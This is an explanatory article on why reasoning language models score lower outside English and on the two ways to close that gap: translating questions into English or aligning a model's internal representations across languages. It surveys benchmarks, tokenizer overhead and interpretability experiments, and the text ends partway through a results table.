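# Translating into English or aligning languages: two ways to carry a language model's reasoning into other languages

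## What is the language gap, and what are the two ways to close it?

Large language models learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Many of the strongest are reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps, the reasoning trace, before their final answer. These models do well on school and competition mathematics in English but often fail the same problems in languages such as Swahili or Telugu. The multilingual reasoning gap is the difference between a model's accuracy in its best language, usually English, and its accuracy on the same questions in another language. Researchers have tried two main ways to close it. One is to translate each question into English before the model works on it. The other is to bring the model's internal representations of other languages close to those of English, so that it can work on the question without an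 explicit translation.

A grade-school problem shows what goes wrong. A basket holds 25 oranges, of which 1 is bad, 20% are unripe, 2 are sour and the rest are good. The number of good oranges is 25 − 1 − 5 − 2 = 17. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave a Swahili problem of this kind to Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model's reasoning trace, which was mostly in English, included the remark "This is confusing" and left the bad orange out of the calculation, an omission that would change the answer above to 18.

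On the easiest problems in PolyMath, a mathematics benchmark with the same questions in many languages, Qwen3-4B got 96.5% right in English and 29.3% right in Swahili. Most of that loss disappeared when Kang and colleagues supplied a correct English version of the question. An error that disappears this way is an understanding failure rather than a failure to do the math.

### Tokens, vectors, encoders and decoders

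Both remedies act on how a model turns written text into numbers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list. The list for GPT-5 has 200,019 entries, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*. Common sequences of characters have their own entries, and the tokenizer splits any sequence too rare for an entry into bytes, the units in which computers store text. A single letter of the Ethiopic script, which Amharic uses, takes three bytes.

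Each token on the list has an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers, often a few thousand long) that the model learned in training. These vectors pass through the model's layers in order, and each layer updates them using information from other tokens in the text. A token's vector after a layer is its hidden state at that layer. The embedding of "bad" is the same in every sentence, but its hidden states in the orange problem depend on the words around it.

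Reasoning models are decoders. A decoder writes the trace and then the answer by repeatedly predicting the next token from all the tokens before it and adding it to the text. An encoder takes in a whole text and outputs a vector for each token rather than new text. Developers train multilingual encoders on dozens or hundreds of languages, often so that a Swahili sentence and its English translation end up with similar vectors. A decoder's layers also work on vectors, so they can take an encoder's output as input.

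### Why models do better in English

The first cause is the training data. English and Chinese dominate the text on which developers train models, as *PLURAMATH* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) points out, and also the tests. A model trained on millions of English word problems and very few Swahili ones has had little chance to connect the Swahili wording to the method of solution.

The second cause is the tokenizer. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, took sentences that exist in parallel translations and counted how many tokens per word each tokenizer produced. Dividing the figure for a language by the figure for English gives the extra cost of that language. These are the results for GPT-5's tokenizer, with the number of words that fit into a context window (the most text a model can process at once) of 128,000 tokens:

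| Language | Script | Tokens per word | Ratio to English | Words in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.22 | 1.00 | 105,108 |
| Swahili | Latin | 1.87 | 1.54 | 68,386 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 2.26 | 1.85 | 56,680 |
| Bambara | Latin | 2.41 | 1.98 | 53,033 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 14,272 |
| Bambara | N'Ko | 10.86 | 8.92 | 11,781 |

The two rows for Bambara, a West African language with two writing systems, suggest that script accounts for much of the difference. Companies charge by the token and models generate text token by token, so the ratio also applies to price and waiting time.

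Because the ratio counts tokens per word, it overstates how many tokens a whole message needs in some languages. Swahili *nimekununulia* is one word and means "I have bought for you", so a Swahili text often needs fewer words than its English counterpart. Counting tokens over whole texts avoids this problem and still shows large differences. Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that GPT-4's tokenizer used 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for the same text in English, and 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian.

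Developers can reduce this overhead by building a better token list. With Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer, Somide's ratio for Amharic drops from 7.36 to 2.47. The ratio for N'Ko barely changes, at 8.73, because none of the tokenizers covers that script well.

It is harder to show that extra tokens cause wrong answers. Lundin and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, compared tokens per word with accuracy on AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions in 16 African languages. More tokens per word went with lower accuracy for all ten models they could analyse and in all five subjects, though only 12 of those 50 trends stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. *TokLens* (2026) found that tokenizer quality also tracks a model's score in each language of MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam benchmark. That relation is partly confounded with the make-up of the training data, because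 a language with little text in the data gets both few entries on the token list and little practice in training. A correlation cannot separate these two effects. For models whose traces are in English whatever the language of the question, the extra tokens affect only the question and the final answer, which are a small part of the total tokens.

### How large the gap is now

The gap depends heavily on the size of the model. The table gives the accuracy that Kang and colleagues measured on the easiest PolyMath problems for five open models from 2025. The Qwen3 models are listed in order of size, and gpt-oss-20b is from OpenAI. All five models were most accurate in English.

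| Model | English | Swahili | Telugu | Gap, Swahili | Gap, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 7.2 | 41.1 | 82.9 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 | 29.3 | 69.9 | 67.2 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 61.3 | 76.8 | 35.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2 | 73.3 | 82.1 | 21.9 | 13.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 17.3 | 14.9 |

English accuracy is close to its ceiling from the 4B model upward, so nearly all the later improvement is in the other languages.

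On the strongest models of late 2026, the gap in widely tested languages has almost closed. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists each Claude model's score in a language as a percentage of its English score on Cohere's *Global MMLU*, a human-verified set of exam questions in 42 languages. Claude Fable 5.2, the largest of the four models listed, reaches 99.2% of its English score in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, reaches 94.0% and 87.0%. At 87.0%, a model that answered 90% of the questions correctly in English would answer about 78% correctly in Yoruba. An earlier version of the page listed Yoruba scores between 52.7% and 80.3%, but it used a different translation of the exam, so some of the improvement may come from the change of test.

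Exam questions in Yoruba are still a fairly easy test. Hämmerl and colleagues tested 27 reasoning models, including closed commercial ones, on PolyMath problems in 18 further languages, from Hindi to Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000 native speakers. They found a persistent gap in performance between these languages and high-resource ones. They capped each response at about 2,000 tokens, which is short for Olympiad problems and may have lowered some models' scores in every language.

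A "low-resource language" is one with little text available for training, but the term has no fixed boundary. Kang and colleagues follow a published classification that puts Swahili and Telugu in the low-resource group and Thai and Bengali in the middle. Hämmerl and colleagues describe PolyMath's original languages, which include all four, as mostly high-resource.

### The benchmarks and where their questions come from

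Seven benchmarks supply most of the evidence on the two remedies.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Where the other languages come from |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 250 grade-school word problems per language | Human translation of problems from GSM8K, an English set |
| AfriMGSM | The MGSM problems in African languages | Human translation |
| MSVAMP | Short arithmetic word problems in ten languages | Translation of SVAMP, an English set |
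| PolyMath | 500 problems per language in 18 languages, from school level to Olympiad | Parallel versions, with the English text as reference |
| MMLU-ProX | Hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | Machine translation, selection among drafts by a language model, correction by native speakers |
| X-CSQA | Multiple-choice questions on everyday common sense | Machine translation of CommonsenseQA, an English set |
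| XNLI | Pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither | Professional translation of English pairs |

All seven benchmarks depend on translation, with English as the starting or reference text. This gives translation into English an advantage. Translating an MGSM question from Swahili into English reverses an earlier translation, so the result is likely to be close to the original English. A question that a Swahili speaker wrote in Swahili has no English original, and it may depend on customs or institutions that English describes poorly. Scores on these benchmarks are therefore better evidence about translated questions than about the questions people actually ask in Swahili.

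Translation also introduces errors. While extending PolyMath, Hämmerl and colleagues found mistranslations in its non-English parts and some wrong answers in its English part. An error in the Swahili text of a problem lowers the Swahili score and so widens the measured gap, even if the model correctly handled the text it was given.

### The two remedies, and an older one

Translate-then-reason, which some papers call translate-test or pre-translation, translates a question into English before the model reasons about it. In the basket of oranges example, a translator turns the Swahili question into an English one. The tokenizer then splits it into ordinary English tokens, and the model solves it like any other English question. The translator can be a dedicated translation system, a second language model or the reasoning model itself. Kang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while Hämmerl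 and colleagues used NLLB, an open translation model from Meta. The reasoning model doesn't have to change, so the method also works with closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's interface.

The drawback of translating is that the model depends on one English sentence. If the translator leaves out the bad orange, the model cannot recover that detail unless it also has the Swahili original. The user may also need the answer in Swahili, which takes no extra work when the answer is "17" but does when it is a page of explanation.

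Multilingual alignment leaves the question in Swahili and changes what happens to its vectors. There are two main forms, encoder stacking and question alignment.

In encoder stacking (some papers call it model merging), the Swahili question goes first to a multilingual encoder, which outputs a vector for each token. A connector, a small trained network, converts these vectors to the length and form of the reasoning model's own embeddings. The reasoning model receives them where the embeddings of an English question would normally enter. Researchers train the connector and usually keep the reasoning model frozen, so its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change. If the method works, the vectors carry the information that one orange is bad. But there is no English sentence to check, so any information lost at this stage shows up only in the trace or the answer.

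In question alignment, researchers train the reasoning model itself to translate questions into English, before or alongside its English reasoning training, so no second model is needed. The model's hidden states for the Swahili question should then be close to those for the English one, so that skill learned on English problems applies to both. When a user asks about the oranges in Swahili, the model can go straight to the solution. The extra training data contains questions in two languages but no worked solutions in Swahili. Encoder stacking and question alignment both require access to a model's weights or embeddings, so they can be used only on open models or by the companies that own closed ones.

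Translate-training is an older option. Researchers translate English problems and their worked solutions into Swahili, Thai and other languages, then train the model on the results. One such training set, MGSM8KInstruct, is a translation of GSM8K into ten languages. A model trained this way can in principle work through the orange problem in Swahili from start to finish.

The method was easier to apply when a worked solution was a few lines long. The traces of current reasoning models can run to thousands of tokens, and Kang and colleagues note that reasoning data in the target language is expensive, above all for low-resource languages. To build their benchmark, Hämmerl and colleagues had native speakers check machine translations of 500 problems per language. The checkers revised 14 problems in Ukrainian and all 500 in Kazakh, correcting mathematical terms, grammar and damaged formulas.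 They checked only questions, whereas a training set has thousands of problems, each with a solution that may be many times longer than the question, and few projects could pay people to check them all.

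## Which step of the work fails in other languages?

When a model gets a Swahili problem wrong, it may have misread the question, made a mistake in the solution, or reached the right answer in its reasoning trace but given a different one in its final response. Translating the question into English mainly helps with misreading, so its value depends on how often misreading is the cause.

To find which step fails, Kang and colleagues divided the work into understanding the question, reasoning, and writing the answer. This division suits the models they tested, which write their traces mostly in English even when the question and final response are in another language. Such a model has to translate a Swahili question into English at the start of its trace, which sometimes includes remarks such as "Let's translate."

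### Repairing one stage at a time

To repair the understanding stage, the researchers began the reasoning trace with the words "I understand the question as" and a correct English version of the question, then let the model continue. The English text came from the benchmark, so no translator could introduce a mistake. The Swahili question stayed in the prompt.

To repair the writing stage, they took the answer from the trace instead of the final response. If the right answer is in the trace but missing from the response, the model lost it while writing. They had no direct way to repair the reasoning stage, so they attributed to it the part of the gap that the other two repairs didn't close.

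These are the results for Qwen3-4B in Swahili on the easiest PolyMath problems, averaged over three runs of 125 problems:

| Condition | Symbol | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | S₀ | 29.3 |
| English version given | Sᵤ | 88.0 |
| Answer read from the trace | Sₜ | 31.7 |
| Both repairs | Sᵤₜ | 90.1 |

The model's best language was English, at 96.5, so the gap H is 96.5 − 29.3 = 67.2 points.

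The effect of one repair can depend on whether the other is already in place. Kang and colleagues therefore used a Shapley decomposition, which measures each repair both with and without the other and takes the average:

φᵤ (understanding) = max{0, ½ [(Sᵤ − S₀) + (Sᵤₜ − Sₜ)]}

φₜ (writing) = max{0, ½ [(Sₜ − S₀) + (Sᵤₜ − Sᵤ)]}

φᵣ (reasoning) = H − φᵤ − φₜ

In Swahili, the English version raises the score by 58.7 points (from 29.3 to 88.0) when the answer comes from the final response, and by 58.4 points (from 31.7 to 90.1) when it comes from the trace. Understanding therefore accounts for about 58.6 points, the average of the two gains, or 87% of the gap. Writing accounts for about 2.3 points, since reading the answer from the trace adds 2.4 points without the English version and 2.1 with it. The remaining 6.4 points or so come from reasoning.

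Kang and colleagues also published accuracies for larger and smaller models, and the same arithmetic gives these figures for Swahili. Because of rounding, the parts may add up to 0.1 more or less than the gap.

| Model | Gap | Understanding | Writing | Reasoning | Understanding as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.9 | 65.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.2 | 58.6 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 87% |
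| Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 32.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.9 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 87% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.3 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 55% |

Understanding accounts for the largest part of the gap for every model, though for gpt-oss-20b it is a little over half. The result is similar on harder problems. On PolyMath's competition-level problems, Qwen3-4B gets only 53.9% right in English, and understanding accounts for 86% of its 25-point gap in Swahili.

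### How far the attribution holds

The formula counts any gap that remains after the English version is supplied as a reasoning failure, but that label may not be accurate for German. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-4B scores 88.0 in German, 8.5 points below English, and supplying the English version raises its score only to 89.6. The formula therefore attributes more than three quarters of the German gap to reasoning, even though the model reasons in English in both cases and has the English question in the second. All five models score lower in German than in Spanish even with the English version supplied, which could point to a fault in the German test questions. Hämmerl and colleagues found mistranslations in PolyMath's non-English parts, and an answer written in an unexpected format could also lower the scores.

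Mistranslated questions can also inflate the understanding figure. Switching to the benchmark's English version corrects the question itself, but the resulting gain makes it look as if the model had failed to understand Swahili.

The researchers also had each model translate sentences into English from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages, and GPT-4.1 graded the translations from 0 to 100. They compared these grades with the model's accuracy on the easiest PolyMath problems in each language, as a fraction of its accuracy in its best language. Across ten languages and five models the correlation was 0.951, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Since the FLORES sentences are not mathematics problems, the result suggests that a model's trouble with Swahili problems is part of a general weakness in reading Swahili. It doesn't show that better translation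 causes better reasoning, because more training text in a language or a larger model should improve both. The experiment with the English version is better causal evidence, because there the researchers changed one thing and accuracy rose.

In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) independently tested models that reason in other languages. They started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no reasoning training, and trained a separate specialist for each of six languages on roughly 10 billion tokens of questions, reasoning traces and answers. They then gave each specialist the same questions in its own language and in English. The specialists still reasoned in the language they were trained in, so only the language of the question changed.

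| Specialist | English questions | Questions in its own language | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 73.72 | 72.41 | 1.31 |
| German | 73.94 | 72.59 | 1.35 |
| French | 73.78 | 72.36 | 1.42 |
| Chinese | 74.54 | 70.80 | 3.74 |
| Swahili | 72.43 | 66.98 | 5.45 |

The scores are averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and code. The Swahili specialist did better on English questions even though it had seen no English in this round of training and wrote its traces in Swahili. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the English version might have helped partly because it matched the language of the trace, but that can't explain this result. Faulty test questions are also a smaller concern here, because Lasbordes and colleagues used a revised version of MGSM that corrects translation errors, and had a language model find and rewrite malformed questions in three of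 the other test sets.

The loss in Swahili is far smaller than the 35 points Kang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B, but the tests differed and the Swahili specialist had been trained heavily in Swahili. A second specialist, trained on the same questions but with English reasoning traces, scored 70.52 on Swahili questions, 3.5 points above the one that reasoned in Swahili.

Misreading may explain few errors when models are much larger and problems harder. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, examined every error Qwen3-235B made on AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 11 languages. Most were flawed steps or miscalculations, including all the errors in French, Russian and Thai.

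This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Skorobogat and colleagues counted errors rather than measuring the gap to English. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems in English and 58% in Thai. Most of its Thai errors would be on problems that it also fails in English, and those don't contribute to the gap. The finding by Skorobogat and colleagues does limit what translation can achieve, because a correct English question doesn't help a model that can't solve the problem in English either.

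### English-like middle layers

If reading is the weak point, it helps to know what happens to a Swahili question inside the model. The best-known early evidence comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama 2, a family of open Meta models trained on text that was 89.7% English. The paper used a technique called the logit lens. A model normally turns a hidden state into probabilities for the next token only after its last layer. The logit lens applies that final step to hidden states from earlier layers, which gives a rough view of the computation at that point.

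In one task the model had to translate the French word *fleur* into Chinese. The last layer gave the Chinese word, but the middle layers gave "flower". In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the researchers found three phases:

| Layers | What the logit lens shows |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | No language dominates and almost any token is about equally likely |
| 41–70 | The English word for the right answer is the most likely |
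| 71–80 | The Chinese word takes over |

Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts, rather than translating into English and back. They think these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained mostly on English. Most of each middle-layer hidden state lies in directions that have little bearing on the next word, so it can't simply be an English word in numerical form. They tested single words on one family of models, and their method reveals only part of what a hidden state contains.

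The specialists that Lasbordes and colleagues trained provide newer evidence that languages share a model's middle layers. Training changed the weights in the middle of the model's 36 layers in similar ways across all six languages, but the changes differed more near both ends. When the researchers copied ten middle layers from the English specialist into the Swahili one, the Swahili specialist's average score rose from 66.98 to 69.09, and its traces stayed in Swahili. In a test on French, middle layers from the German or Chinese specialist did not produce a similar gain.

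### Does closeness to English predict a right answer?

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, with between 3.5 billion and 122 billion weights, on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. For each model and language, it measured how closely the pattern of middle-layer hidden states for a set of sentences matched the pattern for the same sentences in English. This similarity predicted scores better than the language's script, family, grammatical distance from English or number of tokens per word. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on knowledge tests and 9.4 points higher on reasoning tests, which were mostly common-sense and reading questions with some grade-school mathematics.

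The comparison is between languages, so it doesn't show whether similarity matters for any particular question. The amount of training text may also explain part of the relation. Uppadhyay and colleagues included each language's resources in their analysis, but only as a rating from 1 to 5.

Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) looked at individual questions in *Can you map it to English?*. Their measure, the Discriminative Alignment Index, applies to multiple-choice questions that exist in English and another language. In their example, the text "I am a cat" can end with "Meow" or "Woof", and the French version can end with "Miaou" or "Ouaf". The researchers took the hidden state of the last token in each of these four texts at a given layer, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction.

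The index is 1 if each English text is closer to its own French translation than to the French text with the other ending, and 0 otherwise. A stricter version also requires the translations to be closer to each other than the two endings are within either language. In Hindi, 92.9% of the items in a story-completion test met the basic condition at one layer and 64.9% met the strict one. With only two endings, an item can easily meet the basic condition by chance.

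The researchers split the questions that the model answered correctly in English into successes, which it also answered correctly in the other language, and failures, which it did not. If alignment matters, successes should be aligned more often than failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, they made 33 comparisons, using three measures of alignment on 11 combinations of language and benchmark. Successes were more often aligned in 30 of the 33, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8. This is good evidence that alignment and success are linked, but weak evidence that the index could be used to predict which questions a model will get wrong.

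Ravisankar and colleagues then tested for cause and effect with activation patching. They ran a failed question in both languages, copied one hidden state from the English run into the same layer of the other run, and checked whether the answer became correct. Of 148 failed Italian reading questions, 68.9% became correct when the researchers copied the state of the second-to-last token at layer 14. Some of that effect is unrelated to meaning, because the copied state may already point to an answer letter such as "B". As a control, the researchers copied states from unrelated English questions with the same answer letter. After allowing for the control, the gain from using the matching English question was 41.2 percentage points.

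The middle layers therefore carry information that can correct the answer. This information may be a better reading of the question or the answer already computed in the English run, since the control removes only the effect of the letter. The models had about 8 billion weights and answered without a reasoning trace. The languages were ones that Llama 3.1 officially supports, such as Italian, Hindi and Thai, so the results may not hold for Swahili or Telugu.

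### Answers that form before the trace is complete

Models with reasoning traces complicate this question because they can do part of the work in their hidden states before writing it down, which researchers call latent reasoning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, measured it in 11 languages with three DeepSeek models. They made each model reason in the language of the question, cut its trace off at various points and asked for the answer immediately. If the model can answer correctly before the answer appears in the trace, it must have obtained the answer without writing it out first.

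Their latent reasoning score combines two quantities. One is a(r), the accuracy when the model sees a fraction r of its trace. The other is g(r), the share of those correct answers that the visible part of the trace already contains:

LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr

The score runs from 0 to 1, and answers that the model could simply copy from the trace don't count towards it. These are the scores for some of the languages:

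| Language | MGSM, 7B model | MGSM, 14B model | MGSM, 32B model | AIME, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| German | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Thai | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Telugu | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Swahili | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

On grade-school problems, latent reasoning increases with model size and is weakest in Swahili and Telugu. The formula for latent reasoning includes accuracy, so some of this difference arises because the models solve fewer problems in those languages. On competition problems, latent reasoning almost disappears in every language, and the models depend on the steps they write out.

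Some of the early answers may be memorised, since the MGSM problems come from a widely used English set. To check, Liu and colleagues took problems that a model had solved without any trace and changed one number in each. Without a trace, the models still gave the old answer in roughly 30% to 40% of cases in most languages. These figures overstate memorisation somewhat, because the old answer was still correct for about a tenth of the edited problems. Memorisation could also explain some of the gain in the experiment with the English version, because PolyMath's easiest level shares problems with MGSM and their English wording may have been in the model's training data.

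With the logit lens, Liu and colleagues found that the right answer rose in rank through the layers in much the same way in every language, which suggests that the models use a similar internal procedure in each. The hidden states differed more between languages, and were closest to those for English in languages with a lot of training text. The link between this similarity and correct answers also varied by language. In German, hidden states were almost as close to English when the answer was wrong as when it was right. In Thai, they were closer when the answer was right, and in Swahili they were further from English in both cases.

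### What the results imply for each remedy

For translate-then-reason, the experiment with the English version gives an upper estimate of what a perfect translator could add. In Swahili, Qwen3-4B's score could rise from 29.3 to about 88. In German it could gain less than two points, so translating every question would help little. Kang and colleagues used this difference in selective translation, which calls a translator only when the model has probably misread the question.

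Encoder stacking is also meant to fix the stage that fails. But the model in Kang and colleagues' experiment received English text that it could refer back to throughout its trace, and encoder stacking provides no such text. The patching experiment suggests that the right vector can correct an answer, but that vector came from the model's own English run and entered at a middle layer, whereas encoder stacking supplies vectors from a separate encoder at the input.

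The specialists provide the best support for training the model itself. The one trained only in English scored 77.00 on English questions and 37.96 on Swahili ones, while the one trained on Swahili questions with English traces scored 70.52 on Swahili ones. A model can therefore learn to read Swahili well while still reasoning in English. However, that training used full worked solutions to the Swahili questions, which question alignment doesn't need. The German result also shows a risk for both forms of alignment, since a model's hidden states can be close to those for English on average while it still gets a particular question wrong.

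## How does translating the question into English work, and how much does it help?

Giving Qwen3-4B the benchmark's correct English questions raised its Swahili score by 59 points. A system in everyday use has to rely on a translator, whose mistakes reduce the gain and can even make it negative.

### From a Ukrainian question to an answer

Translate-then-reason has two steps, plus a third if the user needs more than a numerical answer. One of the easiest problems in Hämmerl and colleagues' Ukrainian test set illustrates the steps. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, uses four to bake muffins for her friends, and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she earn a day?

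First, the translator turns the Ukrainian text into English. Mathematical questions need extra care because many contain formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting code that is the same in every language. While building their benchmark, Hämmerl and colleagues found that some systems translated the LaTeX commands along with the words, or damaged the dollar signs that mark the start and end of a formula. They wrote a script to find such damage, and a translation pipeline could run a similar check on every question.

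Second, the reasoning model receives the English question with an English instruction to mark its final answer. It calculates that 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs are left to sell, for 9 × 2 = 18 dollars.

Third, the translator turns any written explanation into Ukrainian, which can introduce new errors. Models are also unreliable at spotting bad grammar in other languages. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, asked 53 models whether sentences in 30 languages contained a grammatical error. The best model reached a correlation of 0.36 with the right answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linguists had picked sentences that fooled at least two of five test models, so scores on ordinary text should be higher. Still, most of the models' mistakes were missed errors, so a model that checks its own translated explanation may overlook errors in it.

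Translation adds a model call, but it also shortens the question. With Qwen3-4B's tokenizer, the easiest problems average 60 tokens in English, 211 in Amharic and 471 in Odia, an Indian language. A reasoning model that does the translating can easily cancel out this small saving. Hämmerl and colleagues tested reasoning models as translators and found that the smaller ones very often used all 2,048 of their allowed thinking tokens on a single short text. Some models also added remarks such as "Here is the translation", which a pipeline has to remove before the text reaches the reasoning model.

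### Four ways to get the English text

| Variant | What translates | Needs a second system | Original question in the reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated translation model | A model built only for translation, such as NLLB-200 | Yes | Usually not |
| Commercial system or stronger model | DeepL, Google Translate or GPT-4.1, for example | Yes | Usually not |
| Self-translation | The reasoning model, in a separate call | No | Usually not |
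| English prompt | The reasoning model, in the same call | No | Yes |

A dedicated translation model is cheap and can run on the user's own hardware. The smallest version of NLLB-200 has 600 million weights and covers about 200 languages. Commercial systems are usually more accurate, but no single system is best for every language. Hämmerl and colleagues asked a native speaker of each of their 18 languages to choose the system that would draft the translations. The Hindi and Odia speakers chose a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, and the checkers revised fewer than 10 of its 500 problems in each language. DeepL's drafts needed 427 revisions in Polish and 500 in Uzbek. These figures suggest that a specialised model can beat a well-known general one, although some checkers may have been stricter than others. The systems were also translating out of English or another widely used language,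 whereas a question has to be translated into English.

In self-translation, the model translates the question into English itself before answering it. *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2023) tested this on five tasks, including MGSM and XNLI. Each model was shown a few example translations, translated the question, and then received the English text in a new call. This consistently beat answering the original question directly. The new call adds no knowledge of the original language, so the models must have had some reading ability that they didn't use when they had to read and solve at once. Translating with NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, generally gave better results than self-translation, though the difference narrowed for larger models.

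The English prompt needs only one call. In *Not All Languages Are Created Equal in LLMs*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2023) told the model to restate the request in English and then solve it step by step. Hämmerl and colleagues used a shorter version that only tells the model to reason in English. Many current reasoning models already reason in English without being told to, so the prompt changes little for them.

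### Gains on earlier models

The first large gains came from models that wrote at most a few lines of reasoning. *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced MGSM and compared several ways of prompting. In one, the model reasoned in the language of the question. In another, Google Translate turned the question into English and the model reasoned in English. The models were a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion weights.

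| Model | Question language | Reasoning in that language | Translated question | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | German | 36.0 | 46.4 | 10.4 |
| GPT-3 | Swahili | 11.2 | 37.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-3 | Telugu | 0.4 | 42.8 | 42.4 |
| PaLM | German | 49.2 | 57.2 | 8.0 |
| PaLM | Swahili | 35.2 | 51.2 | 16.0 |
| PaLM | Telugu | 45.6 | 49.6 | 4.0 |

Translating the Telugu questions into English raised GPT-3's score by 42.4 points and PaLM's by 4.0, though both models received the same translations. GPT-3 could solve almost none of the questions in Telugu, while PaLM scored nearly as well in Telugu as it did on the translations. The gain from translation therefore depends as much on how well the model handles the original language as on the translator.

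Shi and colleagues also had the models reason in English about the untranslated question. Averaged over the eleven languages, PaLM scored 48.1 when it reasoned in the language of the question, 51.3 when it reasoned in English, and 55.0 when the question was translated into English. For GPT-3, the three averages were 26.4, 31.6 and 45.6. Reasoning in English helped GPT-3 much less than translating the question did, which fits the finding that most of the gap comes from misreading the question.

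Later work found more exceptions. *Is Translation All You Need?* (Chaoqun Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to real user requests and to models whose training did not centre on English. Translation improved the English-centred models' performance on standard language tasks. On tasks that depend on culture, prompts in the original language tended to work better, and results varied between models.

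### PluraMath: when translation lowers scores

Hämmerl and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison. They gave 27 models the question and instructions in the original language, which they call the base prompt. They also tested 19 of these models, all with open weights, in two other set-ups. One kept the original question and added a system instruction to reason step by step in English. The other used the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200 to translate the question back into a high-resource language.

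The benchmark has four difficulty levels, and harder problems count for more. If a₁ to a₄ are the percentages a model gets right from the easiest level to the hardest, its score is:

score = (a₁ + 2a₂ + 4a₃ + 8a₄) / 15

A model that solves every problem on the easiest level and none above it scores 6.7. Many models did little better, partly because responses were limited to about 2,000 tokens. In English, Qwen3-235B solved 92.8% of the easiest problems, 3.2% of those on the next level and none above, for a score of 6.6. So for most open models, the scores mainly reflect how well they solve grade-school word problems.

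These are average scores over the 18 languages for eight of the models. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is much larger than the rest.

| Model | Base prompt | English reasoning | Back-translated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 5.1 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.8 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
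| Nemotron3-Nano-30B | 5.5 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.2 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 6.4 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.4 |

Reasoning in English helped some models and hurt others. Gemma-3-4B, which otherwise reasons in the language of the question, gained the most. Human checkers found that it reasoned in the question's language on 94% of the easiest problems they sampled in the added languages. DeepSeek-V3.2 also often reasoned in the language of the question, but it lost half a point when instructed to use English. All five Qwen3.5 models scored lower with the English instruction.

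Hämmerl and colleagues note that some of the gains may come from the words "step by step", which the base prompt lacks. Scores on English questions help separate this effect from that of translation, because those questions are already in English. Gemma-3-4B fell from 13.3 to 12.7 in English, so its gain in the other languages probably comes from reasoning in English. Nemotron3-Nano-30B rose from 9.5 to about 11 in English, a gain of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.3 points in the added languages.

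Back-translation did worse. It raised the average for only four of the 19 models, all of them with fewer than 3 billion weights and very low scores to begin with. Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost about four points each. The results for Ministral-3-8B show how much the effect varies by language:

| Language | Base prompt | Back-translated question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odia | 1.5 | 4.4 | +2.9 |
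| Kazakh | 5.9 | 6.8 | +0.9 |
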